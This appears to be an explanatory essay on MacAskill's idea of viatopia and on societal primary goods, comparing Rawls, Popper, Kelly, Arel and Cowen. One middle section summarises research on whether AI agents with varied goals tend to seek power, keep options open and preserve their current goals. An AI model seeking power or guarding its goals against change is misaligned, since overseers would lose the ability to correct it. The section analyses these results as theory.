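# Measurable societal goods as intermediate targets for a good long-run future

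## The problem of steering toward a future nobody can describe

Societal primary goods are things a society would benefit from having, whatever future its members are aiming for. The philosopher William MacAskill proposed the term in *Viatopia* (2026), a short essay for Forethought, a research nonprofit that studies the transition to very advanced AI. The term responds to a practical difficulty: governments, companies and voters make choices whose effects may last for centuries, but nobody can say with much confidence what a society should look like by then. A society can still adopt an intermediate target, meaning a condition to aim for now because people expect it to lead to a good long-run outcome.

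MacAskill was writing about the arrival of AI that far exceeds the best humans in every domain, and he complained that almost nobody had described a good society after that transition. The same difficulty arises with any change large enough to settle a society's institutions for a very long time.

### Three stances toward the long run

Utopianism is the view that people should work out what an ideal society would be and then build it. MacAskill rejects it because of its record. From Plato's *Republic* onwards, writers have confidently described perfect societies, many of which later readers have found repellent. If earlier generations kept getting this wrong, the present one probably has too.

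Karl Popper, the philosopher of science who wrote *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945) against totalitarianism, tried to explain why such plans fail. According to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper*, he held that society is too complex for anyone to foresee all the effects of a reform, and that larger reforms have more unforeseen effects. A planner who remakes many institutions at once cannot tell which change caused which result. Remaking a whole society also takes concentrated power, and those who hold it tend to silence the critics who could report the damage. Popper also argued that nobody can predict the course of history, because what people know affects what they do, and nobody can know today what people will discover later. These arguments do not depend on his account of Plato as an ancestor of totalitarianism, in which classicists found errors.

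Popper's alternative was piecemeal social engineering, in which a reformer makes a limited change to one institution to address a concrete problem, such as unemployment, then watches what happens and adjusts. The worst suffering is addressed first. Popper thought that people who suffer have a moral claim on others' help that people who only want more happiness do not. He also thought that people agree more easily about suffering, since they can recognize poverty, war and disease even if they never settle what the highest happiness is.

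Kevin Kelly, a founding editor of *Wired* magazine, later named a similar outlook "protopia". The word dates from Kelly's 2010 book *What Technology Wants*, according to a *New York Times* article quoted in *Kevin Kelly's protopia*. As Big Think presents the idea, nobody would notice if the world improved by 1% once, but improving by 1% every year would change it a great deal (it would be twice as good after about seventy years). Kelly focuses more on technology than on political reform. In an interview that Haldar excerpts in *Technium*, Kelly grants that each new technology creates almost as many problems as it solves, but does not accept that the two cancel out.

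MacAskill treats Popper and Kelly as holding one position, that we should fix the most urgent problems one by one without any larger picture of where society should go. He objects that this doesn't help us rank problems when many large ones arrive together. That is a little unfair to Popper. In a passage reproduced on the website leontrolski, Popper allows that the piecemeal politician "may or may not have a blueprint of society" in mind, and relieving the worst misery first is itself a ranking. But his ranking favours harms people can already see over a small chance of a permanent loss, which causes no visible misery until the loss has happened.

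MacAskill proposes aiming for what he calls viatopia (meaning "by way of this place"), an intermediate state of society that is on track for a near-best future, even though nobody yet knows what that future is. Similarly, travellers lost in the wilderness can climb to higher ground to look for a way out. MacAskill and the philosopher Toby Ord had earlier promoted one candidate for viatopia, the "long reflection", a stable period in which humanity is safe from calamity and debates what a flourishing society would be.

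The three stances can give different advice. In an April 2026 interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, MacAskill applied them to the development of advanced AI. A utopian might build an AI around a favoured moral theory and hand decisions over to it. A protopian might want to go as fast as possible because of the number of people who die each year from causes that AI might eliminate. Someone aiming at viatopia would accept slower medical progress if speed raised the chance of a permanently bad future. The interviewer, Rob Wiblin, pointed out that a protopian could also count the risk of AI killing everyone soon, since that is a near-term problem too. MacAskill replied that this risk is harder to evaluate than existing deaths, and that protopianism offers no grounds for calling one much more important than the other.

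Wiblin also asked whether the idea was vacuous. Few people would disagree with its advice, which is to reach a very good future by first reaching a position from which one is likely. MacAskill conceded that viatopia is "not the most substantive thing" and described it as a framework for organising thought. That seems right, because the advice is useful only with an account of what puts a society in a good position. MacAskill took the model for that account from political philosophy.

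### Rawls's primary goods and a counterpart for societies

The philosopher John Rawls faced a comparable gap in knowledge about individuals. In *A Theory of Justice*, first published in 1971, Rawls (1999) imagined people choosing the basic rules of their society behind a "veil of ignorance", without knowing their own talents, social position or convictions. They cannot choose rules that favour their goals because they do not know what those goals are. Rawls therefore has them seek primary goods, which every rational person has reason to want because they are normally useful whatever that person's plan of life.

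Rawls divided these goods into two groups. The social primary goods are those that a society's main institutions distribute: rights, liberties and opportunities, income and wealth, and the social bases of self-respect. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Original Position* explains these social bases as the features of institutions that make people confident that others respect them and that their plans are worth pursuing. The natural primary goods are health and vigour, intelligence and imagination. Institutions affect these too, but control them less directly, and Rawls's principles of justice govern only the social goods. MacAskill's one-sentence summary combines the two groups, listing health and intelligence with freedom of thought, free choice of occupation and material wealth. The Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *John Rawls* reports that critics soon described ways of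 life in which one of the primary goods would be useless, and that Rawls found a new defence for the list.

To get from Rawls's idea to his own, MacAskill puts a society in the place of the person and an aim in the place of the plan of life. An aim here is any final conception of a good future that a person or society might hold or come to hold. He gives five examples of societal primary goods:

- material abundance;
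- scientific knowledge and technological capability;
- the ability to coordinate, so that societies avoid war and other contests in which the parties together lose more than they gain;
- the ability to reap gains from trade;
- very low levels of catastrophic risk.

MacAskill calls the list provisional. Several items would also appeal to a piecemeal reformer like Popper, who wanted less poverty and less war. The idea of a waystation gives a different reason for wanting them, which may change their order of priority.

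The analogy with Rawls is looser than the shared name suggests. Rawls counts social goods to compare how much each person has, whereas MacAskill's five goods describe a society as a whole and include none of the liberties at the head of Rawls's list. A country could therefore be rich, inventive, peaceful and safe from catastrophe while a small ruling group owned nearly everything and most people lacked those liberties. Rawls also stipulates ignorance to make the choice fair, and the people behind the veil learn nothing more before they choose, whereas a real society can postpone some decisions and learn more about what it values.

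MacAskill separately lists conditions that help a society steer, including open options and sound collective deliberation. These may matter more to him than the five societal primary goods. In an earlier description, quoted in *Why viatopia is important*, he suggested that viatopia is plausibly a society with very low existential risk, many flourishing moral viewpoints, many possible futures still open and major decisions made thoughtfully. Only the first of these conditions corresponds to one of the five goods, and the description doesn't mention abundance, technology or trade.

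### What counts as a viatopia

The notes to the newsletter edition of the essay, Forethought's *What sort of post-superintelligence society should we aim for?*, define a viatopia precisely as a society whose expected value is at least half the value of a guaranteed best feasible outcome. Expected value is the sum of the values of all possible outcomes, each multiplied by its probability. A "best feasible" outcome is one at the 99.99th percentile of how well things could go, as judged from today, so the present probability of a better outcome is only one in ten thousand.

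Suppose the best feasible outcome is worth 100, so the threshold is 50. A society with a 40% chance of losing everything of value would still qualify if it had a 60% chance of an outcome worth 90, because its expected value would be 0.6 × 90 + 0.4 × 0 = 54.

If the bad outcome is instead worse than nothing, say −20, the total drops to 46 and the society no longer qualifies. A society certain to reach an outcome worth 55 does qualify, although it has no chance of a near-best future if "near-best" means at least 90% as good as the best, the figure MacAskill used in the 80,000 Hours interview. A society can therefore pass the formal test without being "on track for a near-best future". For people who doubt that value can be put on a numerical scale, MacAskill also offers a variant in which a viatopia has a very high probability of a near-best outcome and a very low probability of an astronomically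 bad one. The society with the 60% chance would presumably fail that test.

An "outcome" in these definitions is a society's whole history, not only its final state. So someone who thinks good results cannot make up for a seizure of power can deny that a benevolent dictatorship leads to a near-best outcome, however pleasant life under it becomes.

By MacAskill's own estimates, the present world falls far below the threshold of 50 on the scale used above. Forethought's *Introducing Better Futures* (2025) gives figures close to his views. Humanity has a more than 80% chance of surviving this century, but if it does, the expected future is less than 10% as good as the best feasible ones. Even if survival were certain, the present world would score below 10.

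Those figures assume that excellent futures are hard to reach. If ending poverty, disease and dictatorship were nearly enough for an excellent future, a society that survived would probably reach one without any theory of waystations, and MacAskill accepts that viatopia would then be of little interest. *No Easy Eutopia* (Moorhouse and MacAskill, 2025) argues that the more likely a near-best future is given survival, the more there is to gain from securing survival, and the less from improving the futures in which humanity survives.

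### Why the definition needs proxies

No statistical office could report whether a country is a viatopia. The outcomes lie in the future, perhaps the very distant future. Their probabilities are those that a highly intelligent and well-informed observer would assign, and no such observer is available. People also do not yet know what scale of value to use.

This is a case of deep uncertainty, in which people do not know, or cannot agree on, the right model of the world, the probabilities, or how to value outcomes. An insurer can price fire cover using records of past fires, but nobody has records of past long-run futures, and Popper's argument about undiscovered knowledge suggests that more study would close only part of the gap. As the example above shows, this uncertainty can change whether a society counts as a viatopia. Two careful analysts might agree that a society's good outcome is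 worth 90 and its bad outcome 0. One puts the chance of the good outcome at 60%, gets 54 and calls the society a viatopia. The other puts it at 45%, gets 40.5 and says it is not. They could argue for years without finding a fact that settles which estimate is right.

A proxy is something measurable that stands in for an outcome nobody can observe yet. Societal primary goods are attractive partly because they seem measurable, or at least closer to measurable than the value of all future history. But using them involves two substitutions. National income per person might stand in for material abundance, which in turn stands in for good long-run prospects, and either substitution can fail even if the other works.

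Relying on a bad proxy is more dangerous when a society cannot change course afterwards. Popper's piecemeal reformer can recover from mistakes because each reform is small and its results soon show. Lock-in is an event after which certain values, institutions or distributions of power become effectively permanent, so a society that discovers too late that it pursued the wrong target cannot go back. Some durable arrangements are more dangerous than others. MacAskill's example is the US Constitutional Convention, which fixed procedures that left later generations free to debate, experiment and amend. A constitution that gave absolute power to one family would have fixed far more.

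The case for aiming at societal primary goods thus depends on questions that MacAskill's short essay leaves open. Would a single target, such as economic growth or the avoidance of catastrophe, serve as well as a list? How can anyone measure a good like the ability to avoid war, and how much of it is worth giving up for more of another? Do the goods appeal to people with opposed values? Does progress on them make a good long-run outcome more likely? How should a society choose among them when people cannot agree on the probabilities?

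The first step is to choose which goods belong on the list, and the argument from utopianism's bad record may apply to that choice too, though MacAskill doesn't take it that far. In Popper's account, ancient Sparta organised itself almost entirely around internal stability and military strength. A Spartan asked what a city needs, whatever its other aims, could well have named those two goods and thought them beyond dispute.

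## How to tell whether a good is useful whatever the aim

Rawls derived his list of goods from what it takes to plan a life rationally. He wanted a better basis for it than what seems obvious in one's own society, which is what a Spartan's list would have rested on.

### From life plans to primary goods

The people behind Rawls's veil of ignorance have to want something, or they would have no basis for choosing one set of rules over another. But Rawls held that principles of justice limit which ways of life are acceptable, so he could not start from an account of the good that already favoured some of them. He therefore used a "thin theory of the good", which contains only what the argument needs. In this theory, a person's good depends on the long-term plan of life that would be most rational for them in reasonably favourable circumstances.

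When choosing between plans, people should take the most effective means to an end. They should prefer a plan that achieves everything another plan would and more, or one that makes some of their aims more likely and none less likely. Rawls imagines a traveller choosing between Rome and Paris. If Paris offers everything the traveller wants from Rome and more, the traveller should go to Paris. But often each city offers something the other lacks, and the traveller has to judge how much each thing matters.

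Plans also get vaguer as they reach further ahead. People know they will want dinner in ten years, but not what they will want to eat. So they should secure general means now and fill in the details later. Primary goods, such as liberty, opportunity and wealth, are general means of this kind. Someone behind the veil of ignorance doesn't know their own plan, but can expect it to go better with more of these goods.

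Rawls accepts that this expectation can be wrong, since some people, for religious or other reasons, may not want more of these goods. He thinks it is still rational to ask for a larger share, because nobody has to accept more than they wish.

Rawls later gave the list a second basis. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he came to describe primary goods as the means people need to develop and use two capacities: to form, revise and pursue a conception of the good, and to understand fair terms of cooperation and act on them. This made the theory less thin, because the list now depended partly on an ideal of the citizen. Someone who rejected that ideal could plan a life rationally and still dispute the list.

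### What changes when a society does the planning

MacAskill's definition of societal primary goods refers to whatever futures "people in that society" are aiming towards. Rawls's chooser has one plan and doesn't know what it is, whereas the people in a society have many aims and often know that these conflict. So a societal primary good has to serve rival aims at the same time, which is harder than serving a single unknown one.

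Rawls also assumes that a planner can rank any two plans consistently and then stick to the better one, which societies often can't do. Majority voting can produce a cycle in which one plan beats a second, the second beats a third, and the third beats the first. Even when a vote settles on a plan, the next government may drop it.

People are also less free to decline a societal good than a personal one. A hermit can give money away. A village that wants to live without modern technology can refuse to buy machines, but it can't avoid the pollution, weapons or surveillance that its neighbours' machines make possible.

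Rawls's assumption that his choosers feel no envy is the hardest step to carry over. They seek as many primary goods as they can get, without caring how much anyone else has. He later argues that a just society would keep envy weak. But factions can care about their relative position without envy. If two parties each want to write the constitution and the better-funded one usually wins, doubling both budgets brings neither closer to its aim, and extra money for one helps it only by setting the other back. Wealth, technology and organisation all work like this when groups want control of the same thing.

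One reply is Eric Drexler's idea of "Paretopia", which MacAskill describes in his notes for Forethought. Drexler argues that AI could make people so much richer that nearly everyone would gain more from making sure this abundance arrives than from getting a bigger share of it. A group with 10% of an economy a hundred times larger than today's would have ten times today's total output. This is a good reply where resources can satisfy people's aims, but it does little for two groups that each want the whole world to follow their religion.

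The problem therefore affects some goods on MacAskill's list more than others. One group can keep technological capability to itself, but it can't have a very low risk of human extinction unless everyone else does too.

### Three selection tests

The phrase "whatever the aim" can mean more than one thing. Let v(a, g) be how well aim a is achieved if the society has good g, and v(a, 0) how well it is achieved without g. Let p(a) be the weight on aim a, where the weights sum to 1.

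- Dominance test: g passes if v(a, g) > v(a, 0) for every a. In words, the good helps every aim.
- Average test: g passes if Σ p(a) × v(a, g) > Σ p(a) × v(a, 0). In words, the good helps on average, once each aim has its weight.
- Worst-served test: g passes if the lowest v(a, g) is higher than the lowest v(a, 0). In words, the good improves the position of whichever aim does worst.

Suppose the people in a society have three aims: scientific discovery, great art and preserving a traditional way of life. Each aim now scores 10, and the society can have good X or good Y.

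| | Discovery | Art | Tradition | Average | Lowest |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Neither good | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 | 10 |
| Good X | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 | 20 |
| Good Y | 50 | 10 | 8 | 22.7 | 8 |

Good X passes every test. Good Y fails the dominance test because it does nothing for art and damages tradition, and it fails the worst-served test because the lowest score falls from 10 to 8. But Y has the higher average, so anyone who ranks goods that way will choose it.

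Y's lead depends on the weights. If the other two aims share the remaining weight equally, Y's average gain beats X's only when discovery has a weight above about 0.27. The lead also depends on treating a point of discovery as worth the same as a point of tradition. If we halve all the discovery scores, X moves ahead, because Y's average gain falls from 12.7 to 6 while X's falls only from 10 to 8.3. The dominance test avoids both problems because it depends only on whether each aim does better or worse.

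The worst-served test gives the same result as dominance when all aims start level, as they do here, but the two can differ when the aims start unequal. If a good moves discovery, art and tradition from 10, 10 and 4 to 9, 12 and 8, the lowest score doubles even though discovery loses a point. A reformer who cares most about the aim that a society neglects would accept that good, but one who insists on helping everyone would reject it.

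The dominance test is the most literal reading of MacAskill's definition, and a good that passes it also passes the other two tests, whatever the weights. But no good passes it if every conceivable aim counts. The philosopher J. Dmitri Gallow proves in *Instrumental Divergence* that when two acts have different expected consequences, infinitely many possible sets of desires favour each of them. Any good that makes a difference would therefore set back some possible aim. Such an aim can be quite ordinary. Great wealth, for example, would defeat a person's wish to belong to the middle class.

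So the dominance test works only with a limited list of aims, and somebody has to decide which aims go on it. Rawls makes a weaker claim than dominance, saying only that people "normally" want more of the primary goods. That claim depends on a view of which aims are common or likely, and the average test makes that view explicit.

### The average test as a measure of power

AI researchers have worked out a version of the average test in detail, because they wanted to know whether AI systems with very different goals would tend to seek power. *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power* (Turner, Smith and colleagues, 2019) defines power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. In its model, an agent moves between states one step at a time, and a reward function, which represents the aim, assigns each state a number. For each reward function R, the optimal value V*(s) is the total reward the agent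 can collect from state s onwards if it acts optimally, with later rewards discounted by a factor γ per step.

Their measure averages the optimal value over a distribution D of reward functions:

POWER(s) = ((1 − γ) / γ) × E[V*(s) − R(s)]

Here E is the average over reward functions drawn from D. Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't control, and the fraction in front stops the total from growing without limit as γ approaches 1.

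Suppose the rewards for different states are independent random numbers between 0 and 1. An agent stuck in one state forever has POWER 1/2, the average of one such number. An agent that can stay where it is or move permanently to a second state has POWER 2/3, the average of the larger of two such numbers. With three states to choose from, its POWER would be 3/4. Having more options raises POWER because the agent can pick the state that best suits its goal, whatever that goal is.

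A society in a high-POWER position could likewise do well at many different aims. But POWER is calculated as if the agent always makes the best use of its position, so it can overstate the prospects of a divided society, which may have excellent options but choose badly among them.

The result also depends on the distribution of goals, as Turner and colleagues acknowledge. If the only possible goal is to be in the state with no exit, that state has the highest POWER. They therefore consider every way of shuffling which states get which rewards. They prove that if one state offers a copy of all the useful options of another, and perhaps more, then across the shuffles it has the greater POWER at least as often as it has the smaller. This result is strong because it holds whatever distribution one begins with. But it counts every shuffle equally, and they note in a footnote that some may be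 more likely than others. Applied to societies, a shuffle might swap the values of a flourishing city and a crater, which would produce an aim that hardly anyone has.

The paper also describes a case in which seeking POWER is a detour for most goals, because a few goals that gain a lot can raise the average. Similarly, good Y has the higher average even though two of the three aims do better under X.

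Gallow considers an ideally rational agent whose desires are drawn at random, with no bias towards any kind of desire. No possible world is expected to satisfy those desires better than any other, and knowing how much the agent likes one world doesn't help predict how much it likes the rest. The agent is then equally likely to prefer either of two one-off acts, so acquiring resources or technology has no general advantage.

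The agent is still somewhat more likely to choose acts that leave less to chance, acts that preserve its present desires, and acts that leave it more choices later. As an example of the last, suppose it can take a prize today, which ends the game, or wait and choose from several prizes tomorrow. It has an even chance of preferring today's prize to any particular one of tomorrow's, but it is much less likely to prefer today's prize to all of them, so it will probably wait.

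This result gives MacAskill's proposal some support on keeping options open but none on abundance or technology. Its support for preserving present desires is awkward for him, because that favours lock-in and he wants people to be able to discover better values. *A Timing Problem for Instrumental Convergence* (Rhyss, Ward and Semler, 2025) argues that rationality about means does not require an agent to preserve its goals. Even if that is right, people who hold an aim now will often have a practical reason to entrench it, and a test of usefulness that starts from present aims could favour doing so.

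Random desires are a poor model of human aims. People who like one possible world usually like others that are very similar, and most human aims need living people, food, knowledge and some degree of peace. This overlap between aims is the best argument for a list like MacAskill's. But it supports the list only for aims similar to the ones we know about, and the list was meant to be useful even though we don't know what people will value later. In an online discussion of a draft, Gallow agreed that the assumption to challenge was how probabilities are distributed over desires, and asked critics which distribution they would use instead, which anyone who applies the average test to societies also has to answer.

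Two further objections would remain even if everyone agreed on the distribution. Gallow points out that a thing can be useful to have but not worth pursuing. Being a billionaire would help with most people's plans, but few people try to become one, because the attempt would take too much effort and probably fail. Similarly, if acquiring societal good X used up resources worth 12 points to each aim, every aim would end at 8, below where it began. The tests therefore need to compare policies, including the resources they use and their chances of failure, and not just end states.

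The other objection is that usefulness depends on the alternative. The philosopher Nathaniel Sharadin, in *Promotionalism, Orthogonality, and Instrumental Convergence*, treats Rawls's primary goods as one case of a general idea, that some means promote almost any goal. He argues that such claims are incomplete until we specify the alternative. Extreme resources promote almost every goal compared with having none, but often make no difference compared with moderate resources. Someone who wants a stick of gum is as likely to get it with one dollar as with a million. Sharadin adds that nobody has shown that a large share of possible goals needs extreme resources.

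"Material abundance" on MacAskill's list is open to the same complaint. Escaping famine serves nearly every aim a population might have. It is much less clear that making a rich country ten times richer would better serve most of its people's aims. Each listed good should therefore come with a starting level and a target level, since it may pass the tests over only part of its range.

### Means that also serve bad aims

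A good that helps people whatever their aims also helps people with terrible aims. I think this is the most serious objection to selecting goods this way, because it applies even to a good that passes every test.

Rawls saw the problem in the case of individuals. We can call someone a good assassin without approving of assassination, since we mean only that the person has the skills that those who hire assassins want. He concluded that we can't work out what is right from rationality alone. His theory therefore adds principles of justice and lets people pursue any plan that doesn't violate them, so nobody has to judge which of the permitted plans is worthier. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy gives the example of racially prejudiced preferences that grew up under segregation. An impartial observer who tried to satisfy all existing desires would count these preferences, whereas Rawls's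 method excludes them from the start.

MacAskill's definition has no such filter. To see what difference this makes, add a fourth aim to the example: permanent rule by one family. It also scores 10 without good X and 20 with it, but its success now counts as a loss, so these scores enter the total as −10 and −20. Let q be the probability that this aim ends up steering the society, with the three decent aims sharing the remaining probability. The expected value without X is then

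10 × (1 − q) − 10 × q = 10 − 20q,

and with X it is 20 − 40q. Good X doubles whatever the society was going to achieve, in either direction. If q is 0.25, the expected value rises from 5 to 10. If q is 0.6, it falls from −2 to −4. Above a probability of one half, the society would be better off without X, although X helps every aim that anyone has. And if each point of the family's success does nine times as much harm as a point of a decent aim does good, the threshold drops from 50% to 10%.

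Another good, Z, gives each decent aim a score of 15 and reduces family rule's score to 2. At q = 0.25 its expected value is 15 × 0.75 − 2 × 0.25 = 10.75, slightly higher than X's. Z fails the dominance test across all four aims because family rule does worse with it, but in this case that is a reason to want Z.

The objection depends on what the weights mean. If p(a) is the probability that aim a is the right one, family rule gets a weight near zero and the problem disappears. But societies do not reliably follow the right aim, so to predict what a good will lead to, we have to weight the aims by how likely they are to prevail.

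One solution is to do as Rawls did and remove unacceptable aims before applying any test. That brings back some of the moral disagreement the tests were supposed to avoid, though perhaps only a little, since people with very different ideals can agree that hereditary tyranny is bad. But people who hold the excluded aims will still use whatever the society builds, so it also makes sense to look for goods like Z, which help most aims and hinder the worst ones.

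A wide distribution of power is a plausible candidate. David Mathers, commenting on the forum copy of MacAskill's Forethought essay, noted that it never mentions concentration of power or wealth, which a society presumably wants to avoid if it hopes to reach a good future. MacAskill's separate conditions for steering, such as decision procedures that help people realise what they value, partly address this, but the five societal primary goods do not. Technology and coordination would be valuable to a ruling family, and a very low risk of catastrophe would help its rule last.

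### Conditions that together suffice

Jordan Arel, an independent writer on long-term strategy, looks for a set of conditions that would together be enough for a very good future, rather than asking whether each condition is useful for many aims. Arel earlier used a related term, "robust viatopia proxy targets", for conditions that matter because achieving them makes a highly valuable future likely. Arel (2026), in *If we get primary cruxes right, secondary cruxes will be solved automatically*, calls the conditions in such a set primary cruxes. A crux is any factor that determines a significant part of how valuable the future will be. If people get all the primary cruxes right, the others will be settled correctly too, so people can leave these secondary cruxes alone for now.

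At the most general level, Arel's two primary cruxes are preventing existential catastrophe and reaching "deep reflection", a state in which humanity has worked out how to make the future as valuable as possible and is likely to act on that knowledge. More detailed sets of cruxes may be interchangeable. For example, either delaying very advanced AI until it is safe or using weaker AI systems to control slightly stronger ones might prevent an AI catastrophe if it worked. A condition can therefore belong to a sufficient set without being necessary.

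Testing for sufficiency can give different results from testing for usefulness. A society might have all five of MacAskill's goods and still choose a terrible future, so a set of useful goods may not be sufficient. A condition can also be vital within a set but worth little alone, as when people know what to do but have no power to do it. Arel's test also avoids the bad-aims objection, since conditions that led equally well to tyranny would not count as sufficient for a good future.

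However, it avoids the objection partly by definition. If deep reflection means having found the best strategy and being likely to follow it, then a society that has it and avoids catastrophe will probably do well. Finding out which institutions or habits would produce that state is the difficult part. Arel calls a fully sufficient set a "useful fiction" to aspire to, because no plan is certain to work, and accepts that some people may think it more efficient to tackle secondary cruxes one at a time. Arel answers that there may be too many cruxes for this, and that some decisions, such as how to settle space, could become hard to reverse before anyone has thought them through.

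A reader replied that people already struggle to identify the cruxes in many debates, that sorting them into primary and secondary doesn't make this easier, and that an example would help. The reader is right about many cases. To know that we can safely postpone a question, we need to know that later people will be able and willing to answer it, and that nothing irreversible will happen first. Still, it is sometimes easier to tell that a question can wait than to answer it. For example, we can leave open whether the best future contains ten billion people or ten trillion, as long as nobody soon rules out either. To judge that, we need to know which actions are irreversible, but we don't need a theory of how many people there should be.

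### Whether a waystation is easier to describe than a utopia

David Mathers also raised a more basic objection to MacAskill's proposal. He asked why people who are bad at describing a utopia should be any better at describing a viatopia. Changing the question gains nothing if they are just as bad at answering the new one, and does harm if they are worse.

MacAskill's essay for Forethought gives a partial answer. A teenager who has no idea what career to choose can still see that a good education will help, just as the lost travellers know to climb. But these judgements rest on experience. We have seen what education did for many earlier teenagers once they grew up. Nobody has compared where a large number of societies ended up thousands of years after passing through different waystations.

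The formal definition of viatopia makes Mathers's objection stronger, because calculating a society's expected value requires evaluating every possible outcome, including the excellent one a utopian has to describe.

The selection tests require much less than this. To conclude that a good helps discovery, art and tradition, we need to know its effects on them, but not which of them matters most or what a society devoted to any of them would finally look like. People have often been wrong about effects too, and Popper's warning about unforeseen ones applies to a waystation as much as to a utopia. But we can sometimes check a causal claim within a few years, for instance by seeing whether a treaty has reduced the number of wars, while no comparable observation would have shown Plato that his republic was the wrong ideal.

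Mathers's objection is therefore stronger against some candidates than others. We can be confident that human extinction would defeat almost every aim people have, even without a picture of the best future. It is less certain that a richer society is better placed to achieve its aims, whatever they are, because that depends on how rich the society already is, who controls the wealth, and what they are likely to do with it.

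## Two proposals for a single target: economic growth and avoiding catastrophe

Material abundance and a very low risk of catastrophe are two of the five goods on MacAskill's list, and each has a defender who would make it the main target. The economist Tyler Cowen argues for economic growth, and the philosopher Nick Bostrom argues for avoiding existential catastrophe, an event that ends humanity or permanently and drastically destroys its potential. A single target would be simpler to use than a list because nobody would have to decide how much of one good to give up for more of another.

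### Broad and targeted attempts

In *On the Overwhelming Importance of Shaping the Far Future* (2013), Beckstead contrasts broad attempts to influence the distant future with targeted ones. Improving education for talented young people is a broad attempt. Nobody can predict what the students will do, but they will probably help other people, who will help others in turn. Stopping an asteroid from hitting the Earth is a targeted attempt, because it aims at one specific effect. Teaching children to be good stewards of the future falls in between. In the talk *How to compare broad and targeted attempts to shape the far future* (2013), Beckstead described the choice as one between improving humanity's capacity to deal with many possible challenges and working on particular pivotal ones.

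The EA Forum's *Broad vs. narrow interventions*, an encyclopedia entry on a website for people who study how to do the most good, distinguishes the number of steps between an act and its intended effect from the number of paths between them. Extra steps make success less likely, while extra paths make it more likely. If a plan needs five steps and each has an 80% chance of working, the plan has a 33% chance. With three such plans, independent of each other, the chance that at least one works is 70%.

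Beckstead also distinguishes an act's benefits by how they affect the future. Curing a child's blindness gives the child a better life. It may also make the country's economy develop very slightly sooner, which Beckstead calls speeding up development. A trajectory change alters the course of history. If Thomas Edison had not invented the light bulb, someone else would have done so later, so he mainly changed the date. But a different group of men might have written a very different US Constitution, and Americans might still be living under it.

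Promoting economic growth is usually a broad attempt to improve the long-run future, and it may do little more than speed up development. Preventing an existential catastrophe is an extreme trajectory change, though people can attempt it by either broad or targeted means.

### Cowen's case for growth

Cowen set out his argument in the book *Stubborn Attachments* (2018) and summarised it in an essay for Cato Unbound. *The Case for the Longer Term* begins with the problem of aggregation. Almost every policy makes some people better off and others worse off, and economists have no agreed way to weigh these gains against the losses. Cowen looks for a case in which the answer is fairly obvious. He thinks nearly everyone is better off in a much wealthier society. Denmark today, for example, is a better place to live than Denmark in 1930. If that is right, we should favour whatever makes a society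 much wealthier over time, which means a higher rate of sustainable growth.

He uses a broad measure of wealth, which the book calls Wealth Plus. It counts a country's output, as gross domestic product (GDP) does, but also leisure, environmental sustainability and other things that GDP misses. He values wealth for many reasons besides happiness. For example, richer societies produce more art and give more people access to it, and he thinks their workplaces tend to be kinder. This makes growth look very much like a societal primary good, since people with different aims can all use the wealth it creates.

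Growth matters so much to Cowen because it compounds. The difference between 1% and 2% growth is hardly noticeable in a single year, but over 100 years, 1% growth multiplies income by 2.7 and 2% growth multiplies it by 7.2. According to Cowen, if the United States had grown one percentage point more slowly each year from 1870 to 1990, Americans in 1990 would have had the living standards of Mexico.

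This argument depends on the distant future mattering. Economists often discount future benefits, treating them as worth a few per cent less for each year they are delayed. Cowen accepts this for money, as when a firm compares cash flows, but he thinks the discount rate on people's well-being should be close to zero. At a rate of 5%, one death today would matter as much as about 39 billion deaths in 500 years. Cowen said in an interview that year, *Rob Wiblin interviews Tyler on Stubborn Attachments* (Conversations with Tyler), that distance in time should not reduce our concern for people any more than distance in space does.

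Nobody can predict all the long-run effects of an act. Stopping at a traffic light changes when people get home, which can change which children they conceive, and so perhaps whether another Hitler is born. If we judge acts by all their consequences, we may therefore seem unable to say that any act is better than another. Cowen answers that a large goal, such as making the future much richer, still has enough expected value to stand out from this "froth" of unpredictable effects, even if a small policy does not. This answer works only if we have good reason to think that growth improves the long run on average, because a large effect could be good or bad.

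Finally, Cowen treats some human rights as absolute, so a government may not torture innocent people even if doing so would raise growth. He describes this part of the theory as a placeholder and doesn't list the rights. These rights play a role similar to that of Rawls's principles of justice.

### What the target would require

In *Stubborn Attachments*, a review on Overcoming Bias, the economist Robin Hanson complains that Wealth Plus includes any good thing a reader might want, so nobody can object that growth would harm something good. I think this is a serious problem for a target. If Wealth Plus includes everything valuable, it is nearly true by definition that more of it is better, and telling a government to increase it gives very little guidance. If it is close to GDP, a government can act on it, but it may conflict with other goods. Cowen tends towards the version close to GDP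 when he defends growth as practical. He told Wiblin that people can measure growth to some extent and know when they are failing. He also points out that GDP indirectly reflects some of the goods it leaves out, since healthier people are usually more productive.

Joshua Kim, a sociologist who took part in the Cato Unbound exchange, accepted the arithmetic of compounding but asked what people should give up for growth. Even with growth below 2%, Kim expected American income per person to rise from about $60,000 to about $90,000 by 2050. Kim asked why, if our grandchildren will be that much richer anyway, we shouldn't accept slightly slower growth in return for better community colleges and a minimum wage of $15 an hour. Cowen replied that good spending on education raises growth, so the two goals conflict less than Kim supposed. That doesn't answer Kim's question for cases where they do conflict.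 Cowen also grants that someone who cares only about happiness has at most modest reasons to want extra wealth once people are comfortable. His stronger case for further growth therefore depends on the other values he thinks wealth supports.

The philosopher Agnes Callard thought Cowen's theory asked for too little. Helping people a thousand years from now, Callard wrote, is like buying a present for a teenager you last saw as a toddler, only much harder. Cowen starts from the radical premise that these people matter as much as we do, but ends by telling readers to work hard, save, look after their families and protect existing institutions. Cowen replied that nothing suggests present policies already maximise growth, and that he would spend much less on the old and much more on the young.

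Callard replied that the book's argument for this change comes from the idea that a new life makes up for some of the value lost when another ends, not from growth. Callard rejects that idea. Security in old age might even raise growth by making younger people more willing to take risks. Callard's argument seems to me the stronger. We can't settle whether to spend less on the old, which was Cowen's main example of a radical conclusion, just by agreeing to maximise growth.

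Hanson also asked which policies Cowen would accept despite their drawbacks. He listed ways governments could encourage long-term thinking, such as abolishing inheritance taxes, giving members of Congress twenty-year terms, or letting people bind themselves for life, even by selling themselves into slavery. Cowen replied on Twitter that he had already endorsed much of the list, that there was plenty of evidence against presidents for life, and that he wanted readers to think about broader questions than particular policies. Slavery would presumably violate one of Cowen's absolute rights, but without a list of those rights, readers can't tell which of the less extreme proposals they would also exclude.

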